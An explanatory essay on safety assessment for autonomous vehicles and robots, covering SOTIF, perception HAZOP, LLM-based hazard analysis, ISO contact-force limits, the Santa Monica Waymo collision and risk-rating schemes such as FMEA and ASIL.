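ISO 26262, the car industry's standard for electronic and software faults, assumes that a function is safe if it works as intended. *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), known as ISO 21448 or SOTIF, covers cases where that assumption is wrong. It deals with two kinds of "functional insufficiency". An insufficiency of specification means the engineers specified the wrong behaviour or left something out. A performance insufficiency means a component cannot do its job well enough in some conditions. The Uber car had both, since its design did not account for jaywalkers and its perception system could not classify the pedestrian consistently.

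The ISO standard applies to everything from driver assistance to full automation. It covers foreseeable misuse, such as a driver who stops watching the road, but excludes cyberattacks, deliberate abuse and direct harm from the technology, such as eye damage from a lidar beam.

Deciding which standard covers a problem can be hard. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a classification of problems in outward-looking sensors, assigns worn-out hardware and crashed firmware mainly to ISO 26262, and spray or a dirty radar cover to ISO 21448. A cracked lens that lets in moisture belongs to both. If different teams handle the two standards, they need to agree who will analyse the lens.

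An insufficiency can be present for years without hurting anyone before a triggering condition exposes it. According to *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (2026), ISO defines a triggering condition as a specific condition of a scenario that sets off a system reaction contributing to hazardous behaviour.

*What's Really Different with AI?* (2025) works through the case of a pedestrian hidden behind parked vehicles. With some invented numbers, the chain looks like this:

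1. Insufficiency: the specification of the software's world model leaves out hidden spaces, so the car cannot predict what a hidden pedestrian will do.
2. Triggering condition: a pedestrian is standing behind a parked van.
3. Hazard: the car carries on past the van at 30 mph.
4. Hazardous event: the pedestrian steps out 15 metres ahead. With half a second to react and braking at 7 metres per second squared, the car needs about 19.5 metres to stop.
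5. Harm: the car hits the pedestrian at about 18 mph.

The remedy is to include hidden areas in the world model and specify how the car should behave near them. If it passed the van at 20 mph, it could stop in just over 10 metres. The training data must then contain labelled hidden areas. The analyst also has to ask when the car might fail to recognise a hidden area, because the remedy may have triggering conditions of its own.

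These conditions need to be fairly specific. An entry that lists only "sensor noise" would leave out how the risk varies with the situation and the kind of disturbance. *When and How Severely* (2026) studied sensor noise in driving models that combine vision and language. A single noise limit for all situations was stricter than necessary in four of the six scenarios. Two kinds of disturbance could also produce the same average error in the car's path but differ in how often they caused severe errors.

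### The four areas

ISO 21448 sorts scenarios by whether the developers know about them and whether they are hazardous:

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Area 1 | Area 2 |
| Unknown | Area 4 | Area 3 |

The aim is to make areas 2 and 3 small enough for the remaining risk to be acceptable. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) summarises how this is done. Analysts search the specification and design for insufficiencies and the conditions that trigger them, and each discovery moves a scenario from area 3 to area 2. Engineers then improve a component or restrict the function, for example by keeping the car off the road in heavy rain. If tests show that the remaining risk is acceptable, the scenario moves to area 1.

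Developers use long road trials and simulations to look for scenarios that the analysts missed. They must also monitor vehicles in service, because drift or new kinds of roadworks can add to area 3 after release. Waymo's recalls, for example, have covered failures in construction zones.

Jaywalking in Tempe belonged in area 2, the known hazardous scenarios. Uber's trainers knew about it, and the NTSB considered it a risk the company should have anticipated. Searching for more hazards would have done little good unless someone had passed this knowledge to the people specifying the software.

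### Guidewords for perception

In *Safety Assessment for Autonomous Systems' Perception Capabilities*, Molloy and McDermid (2022) adapt HAZOP to find insufficiencies in perception. They reason that the decision-making software has to rely on the picture it receives because it has nothing to check that picture against. They call a picture that differs significantly from reality a "hazardous internal system state" and apply guidewords to the information in the picture.

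They returned to the original HAZOP guidewords because the simplified software version, SHARD, assumes fairly simple data, and a camera image is anything but simple. They dropped "before" and "after" and added "intermittent". Seven of their ten guidewords are shown here:

| Guideword | Meaning for perception | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No or not | Misses something relevant | Pedestrians partly hidden by trees |
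| More | Finds too many things | Joints in concrete mistaken for taxiway lines |
| As well as | Finds something that is not there | A Tesla shows a cloud as a lorry |
| Other than | Gives the wrong classification | A Tesla takes the moon for an amber traffic light |
| Reverse | Gets the sign of a value wrong | A pedestrian who is approaching seems to be moving away |
| Late | Finds something too late for a safe response | Herzberg, 1.2 seconds before impact |
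| Intermittent | Object or classification comes and goes | Herzberg's repeated reclassification |

Molloy and McDermid say that the Uber software identified Herzberg as a pedestrian 1.2 seconds before impact. In the NTSB's timeline, the software classified her as a bicycle at that point. The example still fits "late" because the software first placed her fully in the car's path at that moment.

The analysis starts from a scenario, which specifies the type of road, the goal and the starting conditions. The team then fills in a table for each piece of information the car uses. For example, a lane-keeping system must recognise the drivable area. Applying "as well as" gives a deviation in which the system treats another surface as part of the road. This perception error might take the car onto the hard shoulder on a motorway or onto the pavement in a town, so it needs a separate entry for each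 type of road.

Each row can lead to a safety requirement. For example, applying "reverse" to the distance to the car ahead gives a negative distance, which is physically impossible, so the software should detect and reject it. Molloy and McDermid mention a medical device that caused two deaths partly because it did not respond to impossible values.

Some deviations are harmless, and the analyst can't tell which ones from the image alone. Intermittent classification was so dangerous in Tempe because another part of the software discarded an object's history each time its classification changed. An analyst looking only at the detector would not have known that.

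The causes column is the weakest part of the published tables. It repeats a few general phrases, such as "incorrect interpretation of camera data", which covers much of the scope of ISO 21448 without identifying what triggers the error. The paper presents a partial analysis as an illustration and does not compare its results with another method's. The guidewords look useful for finding deviations, but a team would still have to find the triggering conditions for each one.

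### Searching for unknown scenarios

Developers can look for triggering conditions by building a catalogue of scenarios. *From Operational Design Domain to Action* (2026) combines 21 driving behaviours with descriptions of the operating conditions. Each combination, such as changing lanes in heavy rain, produces a set of test scenarios with pass/fail criteria. Developers could also label their fleet's driving records with the same behaviours and conditions to see which combinations the fleet has never encountered. The paper leaves a score for this coverage to future work.

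Simulation can test combinations of conditions that would be rare or dangerous on a real road. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026) describes a system that writes scene layouts with features such as clutter, narrow passages and blocked views, then runs them in a simulator. If the navigation software crosses a safety boundary, the system flags the layout as an area 3 scenario. Otherwise it labels the layout "known safe". This label overstates the result, since a successful run covers only one layout in one simulator. The layouts also use a coarse set of symbols instead of realistic images, so the search is unlikely to find a hazard caused by glare.

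A search may find nothing new because few hazards remain, but there are other explanations. Suppose 100 different triggering conditions remain, and each appears in one simulation run in a million. Together they appear in about one run in 10,000. The chance that 10,000 random runs will miss all of them is:

(1 − 1/10,000)^10,000 ≈ 37%

If 100 scenarios lead to a hazard, a search that finds one of them leaves 99 undiscovered. Developers can steer the search towards difficult scenarios to find failures sooner, but the share of runs that fail is then a poor estimate of how often failures would happen on the road.

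More runs will not reveal a hazard that the catalogue cannot describe. If the catalogue contains pedestrians and cyclists but nobody walking beside a bicycle, the search will never produce the Tempe scenario. Checking driving records for events that the catalogue cannot describe can reveal missing categories, but only for events that the fleet has already encountered.

### Robots that take open-ended instructions

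Car developers know that the car's task is to drive, but developers of a household robot that accepts spoken or written instructions have no fixed list of tasks to analyse. If someone asks the robot to take hot coffee to their daughter, the danger depends on the coffee, the daughter's age and what is on the floor. Two proposals from 2026 use language models to analyse such instructions.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ARGOS*, describe a system that turns an instruction into safety requirements. Its inputs are the instruction with a short description of the situation, a list of the robot's capabilities, and text from standards such as ISO 13482, which covers personal care robots. It also uses a rule base in which experts have described the physical properties of people, places and tasks. One of the paper's examples is a robot delivering hot soup while a child is playing:

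1. A parser picks out the relevant items, such as "child" and "delivery".
2. The system finds matching entries in the rule base. The entry for a child gives a height of 80 to 120 centimetres and the ability to dart sideways within 0.3 seconds.
3. A language model combines up to three of these factors into a hazard scenario. Here, the child runs in front of the robot, the robot makes an emergency stop, and the soup spills and scalds the child.
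4. The model checks the usual precaution against the robot's limits and the standards, then writes a requirement. The robot must limit its deceleration when it is carrying something hot and might collide with someone.

A conventional analysis might have listed the collision and recommended the emergency stop that causes the scald. Gentler braking reduces the risk of a scald but lengthens the stopping distance, so an engineer still has to decide how to balance the two risks.

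Chen and colleagues expanded 48 situations into 365 hazard scenarios. Another language model scored them out of 10 on how well they uncovered rare or hidden risks. ARGOS averaged 8.21, compared with 6.73 for the same underlying model without the rule base and 6.57 when that model reasoned step by step. Three human reviewers then scored a sample of 108 scenarios without knowing which method had produced them. They also ranked ARGOS highest, but gave it 7.26, compared with 8.56 from the language model. The reviewers found the step-by-step answers repetitive, including one that mentioned slipping six times.

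A language model also scored the final safety requirements. The full system averaged 7.97, compared with 7.85 without the text of the standards and 7.38 with neither the standards nor the rule base. Most of the improvement therefore came from the physical descriptions.

The scores measure the quality of what ARGOS produced, not how much it missed. ARGOS instructs its language model not to introduce any object or event that the description does not mention. This keeps the model from inventing hazards, but if the description omits a dog asleep in the hallway, ARGOS cannot warn that the robot might hit it. Chen and colleagues present ARGOS as an assistant for experts, not a replacement.

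Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems*, analyse each command when it arrives. Their system, SafeGate, takes the command, a description of the scene, a profile of the person and the robot's capabilities. It has six stages:

1. A language model looks for physical, psychological, operational and consequential hazards in the task, the surroundings and the person's circumstances, which makes 12 cells to fill. It also lists missing information, such as the daughter's age.
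2. The system matches each hazard to a human-written template that specifies how to prevent it.
3. Fixed rules decide what happens next. The system rejects a command if it involves a severe hazard that nobody can prevent, such as throwing a knife at someone. It defers if critical information is missing, a hazard has no template, or there is too much uncertainty about a serious hazard. Otherwise it authorises the command.
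4. For an authorised command, the system writes a Task Safety Contract. This contains invariants, which must hold throughout the task, guards, which must hold before a particular action, and abort conditions, which stop the robot immediately.
5. Software checks the robot's plan against the contract before anything moves.
6. A monitor checks the contract before and after each action. If the robot breaks the contract, it stops, and its planner cannot restart it.

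For the coffee, an invariant might require the cup to stay upright. A guard might prevent the robot from letting go until the daughter has a firm grip, and an abort condition might stop the arm if a toddler reaches towards the cup.

Obi and colleagues tested the first three stages on 230 commands, including 83 safe ones and 100 unsafe ones:

| System | Safe commands authorised | Unsafe commands authorised | Ambiguous commands deferred |
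|---|---|---|---|
| SafeGate | 92.8% | 0% | 28.3% |
| GPT-4o alone | 51.8% | 0% | 91.3% |
| SELP, an earlier safety system | 85.5% | 26% | Cannot defer |
| RoboGuard, an earlier safety system | 74.7% | 39% | Cannot defer |

SafeGate had the best balance between allowing safe commands and stopping unsafe ones. Its main weakness was that it asked for clarification on fewer than three in ten ambiguous commands. GPT-4o asked about far more of these, but also about nearly half of the safe commands. The perfect score on the 100 unsafe commands is encouraging, but a system that wrongly authorised 3% of unsafe commands would still have about a 5% chance of achieving it.

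SafeGate also blocked all 30 hazardous tasks in a simulated home, while RoboGuard authorised 28 of them. The test included no safe tasks, so a system that refused everything would have done equally well. The paper's results from a real robot are only qualitative, so the contract and monitoring stages have the least evidence. When a hazard has no template, SafeGate asks the user to create one, which a safety engineer might manage but an ordinary user probably would not.

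### Before deployment or at run time?

Analysis before deployment gives people time to question the results and test the precautions, but people cannot examine every possible command. Checking commands at run time takes account of the actual room and person, but it relies on a language model's judgement, possibly with nobody reviewing it. An update to the model could also suddenly change the hazard analysis.

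Run-time analysis can also be too slow. *Embodied Hazard Mitigation using Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Mobile Robots* (Sotomi, Kodi and colleagues, 2025) describes tests of a robot that used its camera and language models to recognise hazards as it moved. The robot was right in 114 of 125 trials (91.2%), although the hazards were large printed pictures that filled much of its view. Its responses took between 2.5 and 25.2 seconds. A factory vehicle moving at 1.5 metres per second would travel almost four metres during the shortest of those delays. Sotomi and colleagues note that the slower answers usually came after the robot had acted.

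Language models can take several seconds to answer, so they are better suited to checking a command before the robot starts than to stopping the robot when a child runs in front of it. Stopping the robot in time requires a fast, simple protective system that engineers have tested before delivery. Engineers can also set limits on speed and force that apply to every command.

The two kinds of analysis need to be connected because an emergency stop that is safe for an empty robot may be dangerous for one carrying hot soup. The command check therefore has to pass information about what the robot is carrying to the protective system. Information should also go back to the manufacturer. SafeGate records the rule and hazards behind each decision, and a hazard without a template is one the original analysis did not cover.

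## Who could be hurt, and how badly

After listing the hazards, analysts have to work out whom each one could injure and how severely. Most of the people a forklift could injure are employees. The employer can train them, mark out walkways and give them safety boots and high-visibility jackets. HSE also asks employers to consider contractors, visitors and the public, and workers with particular requirements, such as young workers, migrant workers, expectant mothers and people with disabilities.

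### From trained staff to passers-by

Factories can control who comes near a robot. *Collaborative robot systems* gives guidance on robots that work beside people without a fence. It was published in 2017 by DGUV, the umbrella body of Germany's accident insurers. The guidance calls for qualified operators, supervised access to keep other people away, and information on risks related to the operator's health.

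Safety measures such as manuals and helmets are impractical for the public, so protection has to come from the machine and from limits on where and how it operates. A robotaxi passenger has chosen to get in, but probably hasn't read a manual. Pedestrians haven't chosen to take part, and a young child may not understand that a car can fail to detect them. People beneath a drone's flight path may not know it is there, and the number at risk depends partly on the size of the area it could hit.

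The same machine can also expose different people in different places. A factory robot arm might be installed in a café to make coffee, where the customers may include toddlers. ISO's *Robotics* (2025), the first part of the ISO 10218 standard for industrial robots, excludes consumer products and service robots that the public can reach. The café could still use the standard's methods, but it would need to check that they suit its customers.

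The assessment has to cover mental harm too. HSE tells employers to look for causes of work-related stress, and DGUV lists "psychical hazard" among the particular hazards of working beside a robot. Suppose a robot hands a worker a new part every eight seconds. The worker may feel unable to pause, or may tense up whenever the arm swings past. If retrained scheduling software cuts the interval to seven seconds, the stress could increase even though the robot stays within every physical limit. DGUV gives force limits for 12 regions of the body but no comparable limit for stress, so the assessor has to ask the workers about it and record who can slow the robot down.

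### How hard a robot may touch someone

ISO published contact limits for industrial robots in its 2016 technical specification, ISO/TS 15066. They apply to "power and force limiting", a mode in which a moving robot may touch a person. According to Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026), in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, ISO moved these limits unchanged into Annex M of ISO 10218-2:2025. In the new standard, "collaborative" now describes the whole application, not just the robot. For example, an arm with rounded edges may be safe when empty but dangerous when holding a knife.

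Each body region has a pressure limit and a force limit. For lasting contact, such as trapping, the force limit is 65 newtons (N) for the face, 140 N for the chest or hand and 220 N for the thigh. For a brief impact in free space, ISO doubles the limits everywhere except the face and skull.

Engineers can convert a force limit into a speed limit by treating the collision as two masses with a spring between them:

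1. The robot has effective mass m_R and moves at speed v towards a stationary body part of effective mass m_H. The body part compresses like a spring of stiffness k.
2. At maximum compression, both masses move at the same speed. Conservation of momentum makes this m_R × v / (m_R + m_H).
3. The moving masses have then lost kinetic energy equal to ½μv². Here μ is the "reduced mass", m_R × m_H / (m_R + m_H).
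4. A spring compressed by force F stores energy F²/2k.
5. Setting these two energies equal gives the highest speed that keeps the force within F:

v = F / √(μk)

*Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces* (Svarny, Rozlivek and colleagues, 2022) gives figures for the UR10e, a common industrial arm with about 30 kg of moving parts. ISO approximates a robot's effective mass as half its moving mass plus the payload, so a UR10e with no payload counts as 15 kg. The force and stiffness values below come from DGUV, the hand's mass from *ISO/TS 15066* (Kirschner, Mansfeld and colleagues, 2022), and the chest's mass from *Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066* (2023).

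| | Hand | Chest |
|---|---|---|
| Force limit, brief impact | 280 N | 280 N |
| Force limit, lasting contact | 140 N | 140 N |
| Stiffness | 75,000 N/m | 25,000 N/m |
| Effective mass of body part | 0.6 kg | 40 kg |
| Reduced mass if free to recoil | 0.58 kg | 10.9 kg |
| Speed limit if free to recoil | 1.35 m/s | 0.54 m/s |
| Speed limit if trapped | 0.13 m/s | 0.23 m/s |

The hand is stiffer than the chest, but the robot is allowed to hit a free hand at a higher speed because the hand is light and moves away. A hand trapped against a table cannot recoil, so Zanella and colleagues treat a trapped body part as infinitely heavy, which makes the reduced mass equal to the robot's full 15 kg. This and the lower force limit for lasting contact reduce the permitted speed to about a tenth of its value for a free hand. If the arm also carries its maximum payload of 12.5 kg, the speed limit drops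 below 0.10 m/s.

Many robots back away as soon as they detect a collision, so a trapped hand may be under pressure for less than half a second. Kirschner and colleagues show that assessors can interpret ISO's definitions in several ways in this case. For the UR10e, treating the collision as a free impact gives a speed limit of 1.35 m/s. Keeping the force limit for brief contact but treating the hand as immovable gives 0.26 m/s. The lower speed limit is more credible because the hand cannot move away, however quickly the robot retreats.

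The formula also doesn't account for sharpness. A screw sticking out of the gripper concentrates the force on a small area, and DGUV rejects any application that exceeds either the pressure limit or the force limit. Svarny and colleagues measured 2,250 collisions and found that in some cases a robot could move at up to four times the calculated speed and still meet the force limits. The results varied with the direction of impact and the way the robot stopped. The formula is therefore useful for planning, but the finished installation still needs measurements.

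### Pain as a stand-in for injury

The pressure limits come from a study at the University of Mainz, in which researchers pressed on 29 points on the bodies of 100 healthy adults until it began to hurt. DGUV's table uses the third quartile of the results, so roughly three-quarters of the volunteers felt pain at or below the limit.

The force limits come from a review of 180 published sources and are meant to prevent even injuries ranked as minor on the Abbreviated Injury Scale, a standard scale of severity. Kirschner and colleagues describe both the force and pressure thresholds as based on pain studies, but according to DGUV, the forces in the worked example are estimates of when injury begins.

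Pain is a practical limit because volunteers can report it without being injured, and it normally begins before tissue damage. Zanella and colleagues note that there is almost no good data on mild injuries, because most injury research relies on dead bodies, crash-test dummies and reconstructed accidents.

Critics object that pain is subjective and is not proportional to collision energy. A needle and a foam ball can deliver the same energy with very different results. Pain limits may also make robots slower than injury prevention requires. *Towards Unconstrained Collision Injury Protection Data Sets* (2024) studies injury more directly, using pendulums to swing robot-like weights into pig specimens that stand in for human hands.

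The dispute may affect the next set of limits. DGUV's *Medical/biomechanical requirements* accepts either the start of pain or the start of injury, such as swelling or a small bruise, as the limit, depending on the collision risk. DGUV has sent newer measurements to the standards committees. *Collaborative Safety*, a project listing from the German standards body DIN, shows that work on a replacement specification, ISO 15066-1, began in June 2025.

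Pain seems a sensible limit for contact between a blunt robot and a healthy adult while data on mild injury remain so poor. It is much less convincing as a limit for the public. A painless push could make an elderly visitor fall and break a hip. A small child's face may be level with an adult's thigh, so a designer who expected a brief impact with a thigh would allow 440 N at that height. The limit for an adult's face is 65 N, and the Mainz study provides no evidence that even this would be safe for the child.

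### Impact speed and injury on the road

When a car hits a pedestrian, the car is so much heavier that the reduced mass μ is close to the pedestrian's mass. Making the car heavier therefore changes the collision energy very little, while doubling its speed quadruples the energy.

Pain limits are impractical for cars because they would rule out ordinary driving speeds. Engineers use injury-risk curves instead, which estimate the probability of a particular level of injury at each impact speed. They often fit a logistic curve to crash records:

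P(v) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a + bv))

Here v is the impact speed, and a and b are the values that best match the recorded injuries. With invented values of a = −5 and b = 0.15 per mph, the probability of serious injury is about 1.6% at 6 mph, 5% at 14 mph and 38% at 30 mph.

A risk curve for deaths will differ from one for serious injuries, and a curve based mostly on adults may not suit children. Vehicle shape also matters, because a tall bonnet hits a child higher on the body. Crash records tend to omit collisions that hurt nobody, which can make low-speed impacts look more dangerous than they are.

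### The Santa Monica collision

On 23 January 2026, a driverless Waymo car hit a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, opened an investigation five days later. According to its opening document, *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), the collision happened within two blocks of the school during normal drop-off hours, with other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby. The child ran towards the school from behind a double-parked SUV. Waymo reported minor injuries.

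NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a preliminary account from March, adds that the child was nine. She had just got out of a car in a queue and crossed between it and the SUV in front. The Waymo was travelling at 17 mph in a school zone with a 25 mph limit, about 40 feet beyond the end of a 15 mph zone. The child fell, then walked to the kerb, and did not need medical transport. The NTSB had not yet determined the probable cause.

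The injury rating depends on the source. Axios' *Feds investigating after Waymo robotaxi hits a child near a school* (2026) notes that police did not report any injuries, but Waymo later reported minor ones.

According to Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026), the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. Waymo also modelled how a human driver paying full attention would have done in what it calls "this same situation", and put the impact speed at about 14 mph. An impact at 14 mph has more than five times the energy of one at 6 mph.

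Waymo's statement does not name the model or list its assumptions. If "this same situation" means that the human was also driving at 17 mph when the child appeared, the comparison is mainly about reaction time. If both cars brake at 7 metres per second squared, a human who started braking only about 0.3 seconds later than the Waymo would hit her at 14 mph instead of 6.

Full attention is a demanding standard, since many drivers outside a school are distracted. But an attentive driver might also have slowed on seeing the children and the queue of cars. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so slowing from 17 to 6 mph takes a distance proportional to 17² − 6² = 253, while stopping from 15 mph takes one proportional to 15² = 225. If the Waymo had been traveling at 15 mph when the child appeared at the same distance, and had braked equally hard, it would have stopped before reaching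 her.

The speeds are approximate, so the calculation is only a rough check, but it shows why a quick reaction does not prove that the car approached safely. NHTSA is investigating whether the car drove cautiously enough so close to a school at drop-off time, how it was intended to behave in school zones, and how it responded after the impact.

### When the software chooses the speed

A conventional robot repeats a programmed path, so an engineer can find the fastest point and calculate the force there. A learned component may choose a different speed, force and path each time. It might move gently in 10,000 test runs and then swing quickly when it meets an unfamiliar object. An assessor who based severity on typical behaviour would underestimate how badly that swing could hurt someone.

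The assessor therefore has to base the worst case on limits that the learned component cannot override. For contact measurements, DGUV requires the assessor to switch off any speed or force limit that is not a designated safety function, or to assume the worst case. Suppose a learned controller normally moves a UR10e at 0.1 m/s. According to Svarny and colleagues, the arm's second most restrictive safety preset allows 0.75 m/s, more than five times the limit for a trapped hand. The assessor has to use 0.75 m/s or enforce a lower limit.

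ISO 10218-1:2025 limits robots in its lowest-risk category, Class I, to 10 kg of moving mass, a top speed of 250 mm/s and a maximum force of 50 N (Ferraro, Freda and Pera, *New standards for industrial robots*, 2025). These limits apply to what the arm could do without any safety functions restraining it, so new software cannot make it stronger.

More powerful robots need an active limit on their kinetic energy. *ContactRL* (2025) places a filter between a learned controller and the robot's motors. If a command would give the arm too much kinetic energy, the filter replaces it with the closest permitted one. The aim is to keep contact force below 50 N. *Safe and Effective Physical Human-Robot Interaction via Directional Kinetic Energy Limitation* (2026) limits only the energy of motion towards a possible contact, so the arm can move faster in other directions.

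An energy limit still depends on assumptions about the person. For a trapped body part, the spring model gives a peak force of √(2Ek), where E is the robot's kinetic energy and k is the stiffness of the body part. To keep the force within 50 N, the robot can have at most 0.05 joules of kinetic energy when it traps a chest, but only about 0.017 joules when it traps a hand. A slow arm can also press hard with almost no kinetic energy, so it needs a separate force limit.

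Robots could work faster if they could detect which body part they might hit. For a smaller arm, Zanella and colleagues calculated an average limit of 2.2 m/s for a free hand, but about 0.10 m/s if the arm might hit a trapped face. If a learned detector makes that distinction, one mistake could let the arm move at the hand limit when it might hit a trapped face. Unless engineers have shown that the detector is reliable enough to be a safety function, the assessor should use the face limit or physically prevent the arm from reaching anyone's head.

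A car's severity rating should start from the highest speed that an independent limit allows, with no braking before impact. On the Santa Monica street, a limiter set to the legal maximum would make the worst case a 25 mph impact, which has about 17 times the energy of one at 6 mph. If an update made the car pass schools at 20 mph instead of 17, that worst case would still apply, but a rating based on earlier trips would be out of date.

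## Rating the risk of robots and road vehicles

Rating schemes combine severity with other judgements, because a bruise on every shift may matter more than a broken leg once a century. Some schemes rank hazards by priority, so that engineers can decide what to fix first. Others set a required level of engineering rigour, which determines how carefully a company must design and test a safety function.

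### The risk matrix

The simplest scheme is a grid with likelihood bands on one axis and severity bands on the other. An assessor places each hazard in a cell and often multiplies the two band numbers to get a score.

Suppose a warehouse puts anything that happens 0.01 to 0.1 times a year in likelihood band 2, and anything that happens 0.1 to 1 times a year in band 3. Injuries that cost 10 to 100 working days fall in severity band 2. With some invented hazards, the scores look like this:

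| Hazard | Times a year | Days lost each time | Matrix score | Average days lost a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGV clips a picker's ankle | 0.11 | 11 | 3 × 2 = 6 | 1.2 |
| AGV pins a picker against racking | 0.09 | 90 | 2 × 2 = 4 | 8.1 |
| AGV drops a carton on someone's foot | 0.011 | 11 | 2 × 2 = 4 | 0.12 |

The matrix ranks the clipped ankle above the pinned picker, although pinning leads to nearly seven times as many lost working days. It also puts the carton in the same cell as the pinned picker, although their average losses differ by a factor of about 67. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) lists these faults, as "risk inversion" and "range compression", among 24 problems with risk matrices. Narrower bands would make the errors smaller, but two similar hazards could still fall on opposite sides of a boundary.

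A risk matrix is quick to use and works well enough when hazards differ widely in risk. It works poorly for choosing between hazards in neighbouring cells or judging a software update. An update could make an accident nine times as frequent, from 0.011 to 0.099 times a year, without changing its score.

### Risk priority numbers

A full FMEA scores severity, occurrence and detection from 1 to 10 and multiplies them to give a risk priority number. A high detection score means that existing controls will probably miss the failure. Chambers gives these scores for the AGV's four failures:

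| Failure | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | Priority number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision system misreads its surroundings | 9 | 5 | 7 | 315 |
| Bad data contaminates training | 8 | 3 | 9 | 216 |
| Path planner cannot settle on an action | 7 | 4 | 6 | 168 |
| Attacker feeds false input to sensors | 10 | 2 | 8 | 160 |

The path-planning failure ranks above the sensor attack, even though the attack has the highest possible severity, so a team working down the list would deal with the attack last.

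The ranking treats the scores as quantities, but they are ordinal, meaning they only give an order. An occurrence score of 4 need not mean "twice as often" as a score of 2. If the team relabelled the top severity as 15 instead of 10, the order of severities would stay the same, but the attack would score 240 and move up to second place. Raising its detection score from 8 to 9 would also be enough to put it ahead of the path planner.

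Multiplying the scores also lets a low score on one scale offset a high score on another. A failure that scores 2 for severity, 8 for occurrence and 10 for detection gets 160, the same as the attack.

One alternative is to sort by severity first and use the other scores to break ties. The attack then comes first and the path planner last. In 2019, the American and German car-industry bodies replaced the priority number in their joint FMEA handbook with a lookup table that gives most weight to severity. Krisper goes further and recommends fully quantitative methods, which estimate actual frequencies and losses. This avoids the arithmetic problem, but nobody has good data on how often attackers will target an AGV's sensors, so an estimate that reflects this uncertainty might span several powers of ten.

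None of these alternatives accounts for links between rows. For example, more frequent retraining, which Chambers lists as a control for the path planner, could also raise the occurrence score for contaminated data.

### Performance levels for robots

Robot engineers commonly use ISO 13849-1, a machinery standard for the parts of a control system that perform safety functions. The assessor answers three questions about the hazard, and the answers give a required performance level from *a* (lowest) to *e* (highest):

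| Injury | Exposure to the hazard | Person could avoid harm | Person could hardly avoid harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slight, usually reversible | Rare or brief | a | b |
| Slight, usually reversible | Frequent or long | b | c |
| Serious, usually irreversible, or fatal | Rare or brief | c | d |
| Serious, usually irreversible, or fatal | Frequent or long | d | e |

The level applies to one safety function, such as the scanner circuit that stops the AGV when someone is too close. For an AGV that could crush people who work beside it all day, the circuit needs level *d* if they could step aside and *e* if they could not. Level *d* allows less than one dangerous failure per million hours on average, and *e* less than one per ten million. The designer must also meet requirements for the circuit's structure, fault detection and software.

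"Avoidance" here refers to the person in danger, so it still applies when a machine has no operator. Whether that person can avoid harm depends on how the machine moves. A worker can sidestep an AGV that follows a painted line at walking pace, but may misjudge one whose learned planner changes course without warning. If an update makes the AGV's movements harder to anticipate, the required level could rise from *d* to *e* even though the scanner circuit stays the same.

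### Integrity levels for cars

ISO 26262 rates each combination of a malfunction and a driving situation. Khastgir, Birrell and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Increased Reliability by Objectification of Hazard Analysis and Risk Assessment (HARA)*, set out the classes from the 2011 edition:

| Class | Severity | Exposure to the situation | Controllability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No injuries | Incredible | Controllable in general |
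| 1 | Light or moderate injuries | Less than once a year for most drivers | At least 99% of people can avoid harm |
| 2 | Severe injuries | A few times a year | At least 90% can avoid harm |
| 3 | Life-threatening or fatal injuries | Once a month or more | Fewer than 90% can avoid harm |
| 4 | None | Almost every drive | None |

The three classes determine an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL) from A to D. In *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles*, Schildbach (2018) adds the class numbers as a shortcut. A total of 10 gives ASIL D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. A lower total, or a zero in any column, gives "QM", meaning ordinary quality management is enough.

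Adding these classes is easier to defend than multiplying FMEA scores. The limits for controllability classes 1 and 2 allow 1% and 10% of people to fail, a tenfold step, and the exposure classes also rise by large factors. Adding the controllability and exposure classes therefore roughly corresponds to multiplying probabilities, but the severity classes have no such spacing.

Monkhouse (2022) points out in *Conceptualising automated driving shared control hazard causes* that the letter starts as a measure of risk and then becomes a measure of design rigour. For example, Khastgir and colleagues show that the 2011 edition recommends injecting faults during software testing at levels A to C, and highly recommends it at D.

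Khastgir and colleagues also tested whether experts agree on the ratings. They divided 12 participants with experience of car safety assessments into three groups to rate a driverless pod with a top speed of 25 km/h. The groups chose A, B and C for the pod hitting a pedestrian or cyclist. After the researchers reshuffled the groups, two chose C and the third chose QM. The same event could therefore need stringent engineering or no special safety measures, depending on which experts rated it.

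The researchers next supplied rules for severity and controllability, based on factors such as speed and time to collision. The groups again gave three different ratings. After another reshuffle, they still disagreed about the pedestrian, but all chose A for the other event, unintended braking, though they disagreed about its severity. Some of the rules look odd. In one case, with all other conditions the same, a pod travelling below 11 km/h counts as harder to control than one at 11 to 16 km/h.

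The study is small, but it suggests that an assessor should record the reasons for each class as well as the final letter. Khastgir and colleagues add that lower levels cost less to develop, which gives companies a reason to choose the lower level when in doubt.

### A depot without drivers

*Functional Safety Analysis for Infrastructure-Enabled Depot Autonomy System* (Pandey, Stevens and Liu, 2026) applies the car scheme to delivery vans that drive themselves between washing, charging and loading bays. Cameras and lidar around the depot track vehicles and people, and a central computer sends each van its path ten times a second. The vans also have short-range sensors and automatic emergency braking.

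The analysis identifies eight hazards, all of which could end in a collision with a pedestrian:

- the van loses its obstacle detection
- it loses its brakes
- it accelerates unintentionally
- it loses its radio link to the depot
- the link becomes intermittent
- the depot's sensors fail
- the central computer makes a wrong prediction
- the emergency stop is unavailable

Pandey and colleagues derive six safety goals from these and rate each in three situations. "Restricted" means the depot limits people's access to the areas where vans drive.

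| Safety goal | Below 10 mph, restricted | 10–25 mph, restricted | 10–25 mph, unrestricted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Van detects obstacles and avoids them | QM | QM | B |
| Brakes stop the van despite a single failure | QM | QM | B |
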